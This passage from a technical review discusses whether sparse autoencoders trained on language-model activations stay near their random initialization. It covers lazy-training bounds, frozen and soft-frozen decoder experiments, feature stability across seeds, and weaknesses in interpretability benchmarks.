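For 100 perpendicular inputs in 100 dimensions, Λ is 1 and λ₀ is about 0.34. With δ = 0.1 and C = 1, the formulas require about 70 million hidden units if both layers train and 7 × 10²² if only the encoder does.

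The weights move only a finite distance during training because the gradient is at most proportional to the remaining error, which decays exponentially. When both layers train, the bound on the encoder's total movement hardly depends on n, while the encoder's initial norm grows as √(nd). The relative change therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and is at most about 1% in the example with 70 million units.

Training both layers needs less width because the proof is easier. If only the encoder trains, the guarantee depends on which units are active for which inputs. A small movement can switch a unit on or off, so the proof requires every weight vector to stay very close to its start. If the decoder trains too, the proof can use the decoder's progress, which depends on the units' activations. Activations change smoothly, so only the total movement of the encoder matters.

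The huge gap between the two widths may therefore come more from the proofs than from the training. Nguyen and colleagues list an earlier bound by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for single-output networks. It covers training only the first layer and has nearly the same form as the better bound here.

### What a lazy autoencoder learns

In the limit of infinite width, the theory also gives the output for new inputs. After training on a single input x, the network's output for a new input at cosine c to x contains x multiplied by

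k(c) = c(1 − arccos(c)/π) + √(1 − c²)/(2π).

This factor is 1 for the training input, 0.47 at c = 0.5 and 0.16 for a perpendicular input. The rest of the output comes from the random starting weights. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights fix k before training begins, so the network doesn't learn which input directions matter.

Tied weights can make training almost unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues show that random weights with variance 2, suitably scaled, reconstruct any unit-length input with an expected squared error of (2d + 3)/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of hidden units. For d = 100 and about 20,000 hidden units, the error is 1% before training starts. This result does not use sparsity or give hidden units that match features.

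The theorem doesn't cover the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers train. It requires more hidden units than training inputs, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained 73,728 units on 500 million inputs. We would need experiments to find out whether such networks stay near their start.

### The first tenth of training

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders train lazily, meaning that their weights stay close to their random start. They tracked a JumpReLU autoencoder with about 160 active units per input on 2,304-dimensional internal activations of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder columns were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines between the columns and their starting directions were still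 concentrated near 0.8.

Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these columns clearly kept much of their initial direction. But a cosine of 0.8 means a turn of 37 degrees, which changes a unit vector by 63% of its length, far more than the 1% in the example above.

The measured cosines suggest that most decoder columns had not yet been pulled consistently in one direction during the first 5% of training, which took about 6,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step if the gradient keeps its sign, and a typical decoder weight starts at about 0.02, so a consistent pull could have turned a column completely within a few hundred steps. The exact cosines depend on the learning rate, which the researchers didn't vary. By a rough estimate, steps with random signs would have left a cosine of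 about 0.75 after 6,100 steps, or 0.93 at half the learning rate.

### Freezing parts of the network

Korznikov and colleagues then tested how well an autoencoder can do if its directions must stay random. They trained three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder columns keep their random starting directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns can move, but after every step the algorithm projects any column that has left the permitted range back to within cosine 0.8 of its start.
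- With a frozen encoder, each unit keeps its random input direction, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

They scored each version in several ways. Probing tests whether the best single unit, or the best five, can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text. Chance would give a score of 0.5. Causal editing swaps parts of the code between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the language model changes the country while leaving other attributes, such as the spoken language, alone. These are averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active units.

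| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe what activates each unit and checked how well the descriptions predicted its activity. The average accuracy was 0.90 after full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder.

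On each score, at least one baseline comes fairly close to full training, but no single baseline does so on all of them, though the paper says that the baselines match full training. Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-unit probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The frozen decoder in the table also depends on the data, because its columns were initialized as random draws with the same covariance as the activations. With uniformly random directions instead, it explained only 43% of the variance.

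Two of the baselines still train the encoder. The description and probing scores both depend on when a unit is active, which the encoder controls, so a unit can respond to a meaningful feature even if its decoder column is random. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for these scores. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of BatchTopK units had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

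Later work also finds that the encoder matters more than the decoder. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) scored sparse autoencoders by removing units and recording the effects. A trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but one with a soft-frozen decoder by only 1.19, and the smaller factor depended on how tightly the decoder was frozen. In vision models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that autoencoders with random decoders left 11–19% of the variance unexplained, with 389 to 1,177 active units. Fully trained ones left less unexplained and used fewer active units in every setting.

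### Small turns matter

Korznikov and colleagues also varied how far the decoder columns could turn. The table shows the results for BatchTopK, starting from uniformly random directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.79 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.85 |

Turning the decoder columns by at most 18 degrees accounts for more than half of the improvement from a frozen decoder to full training. At 18 degrees, each column has a learned part of length 0.31 and a random part of length 0.95. If 160 equally active units had learned parts in the same direction, these would add up to a length of about 50, while the random parts would mostly cancel, leaving about 12. The learned parts can therefore dominate the reconstruction even though every column still points mostly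 in its starting direction.

The last two rows also show that full training isn't confined to the region around the start. The two runs had the same starting weights, data order and settings, so their results would have been identical if no column had ever crossed the 0.8 limit and triggered the projection. At least some columns must therefore have turned by more than 37 degrees, although the paper doesn't report how many were beyond that limit at the end.

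### Can a soft-frozen decoder match a feature?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder practically can't represent true features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

This calculation requires an exact match. But in their synthetic experiment, they counted a feature as recovered if a column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, which is an angle of at most about 37 degrees. A column that turns 37 degrees can therefore recover a feature that was up to 74 degrees away at the start, where the cosine similarity is 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28.

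In d dimensions, the cosine t between a fixed direction and a random one has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), so the chance of starting close enough depends strongly on d.

| | 100 dimensions, 3,200 units | 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given unit starts within cosine 0.28 | 0.0023 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| Expected number of such units per feature | 7 | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ |

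With the sizes from the synthetic experiment, almost every feature has several decoder columns that start close enough to reach it, so a soft-frozen decoder could in principle recover nearly all the features. On the language-model activations, it could recover practically none. With 73,728 units, the expected number of columns close enough to reach a given feature falls to one at around 220 dimensions.

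The argument is therefore right for the language model at this standard of recovery. But a column that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn 37 degrees toward it and reach a cosine of 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random columns would start at a cosine of about 0.09 and could reach 0.67. These values are far above the 0.02 expected by chance, so a soft-frozen decoder may contain a lot of information about the features, and its good scores don't show that random directions are enough. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of that, and it reconstructs much worse.

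### What changes between random starts

Training the same autoencoder from different starts can also show how much of the start survives. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Each had 16,384 hidden units, with 64 active at a time. All the runs used the same billion inputs in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

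For each decoder column in one run, the researchers calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 0.75. They classed 52% of columns as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The stable columns can't have stayed within cosine 0.8 of their starts. Independent random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so whatever two runs share must come almost entirely from the data. A unit-length column at cosine 0.8 to its start has a learned part, perpendicular to the start, of length 0.6. Even if two such columns have identical learned parts, their cosine is only about 0.6² = 0.36. Chance overlaps among thousands of columns could raise this somewhat, but not to 0.7. So at least half of the columns in these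 networks moved well away from their starting directions.

Units with unstable columns were active on 0.18% of inputs on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as particular letters at the start of a word. Removing a set of stable units reduced the explained variance much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable columns differed between runs but occupied similar subspaces. Their leading directions in one run captured the unstable columns of another run nearly as well as those of the same run. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors is spread across, was 59–65% of the full dimension for unstable columns and 80–81% for stable ones. This difference may arise partly because there were far fewer unstable columns. Even random subspaces with about 60% of the dimensions would overlap considerably.

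Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The columns for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. As in a linear autoencoder, the data determine the subspace, and the starting weights help determine the directions within it.

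### The sparsity constraint affects stability

How much the start matters also depends on how the autoencoder limits activity. The table shows results for the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type | Active units | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 10% | 52% |
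| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 12% | 50% |

The penalty gives the most reproducible columns but the worst reconstruction. With TopK, allowing more active units improves reconstruction but makes the columns less reproducible, probably because more combinations of directions then fit the data about equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues changed the starting point but kept the objective the same, initializing new autoencoders with the columns that reappeared most often across runs. After brief training on about 2 million inputs, the new autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as the originals and had far fewer unstable columns. Solutions with similar reconstruction can therefore differ in stability, and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches. However, training also moved some columns toward less reproducible directions, so the objective may also favour some instability.

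These results don't seem to depend on the matching rule. Requiring each column to match a different column in the other run gave almost the same matches. In a vision model, Choi and colleagues paired units either by their decoder columns or by the images that activated them, and the types of autoencoder ranked in the same order either way. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match.

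### Training length and weak scores

The early measurements from Gemma and the stable columns from GPT-2 are compatible if reconstruction improves before the columns stabilize. Five percent of the Gemma run is only 25 million inputs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the similarity. The hidden units can keep changing after the loss levels off, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues.

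More training doesn't remove all the dependence on the start. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable columns fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion inputs.

The scores may also hide differences between random and learned directions. On Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, one of the frozen decoders explained none of the variance and its probing score was exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. An edit that does nothing probably scores about 0.5, because it leaves all the other attributes unchanged. Similar scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

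Other researchers have also found problems with the standard tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that two scores in the most widely used test suite are unfit for use, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also consider tests on language models too noisy to show which type of autoencoder is better.

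Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that autoencoders had about equally interpretable units whether they were trained on language models with random weights or learned ones. The results were less reproducible with random weights, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, units could still get high interpretability scores, but the share of stable columns fell sharply.
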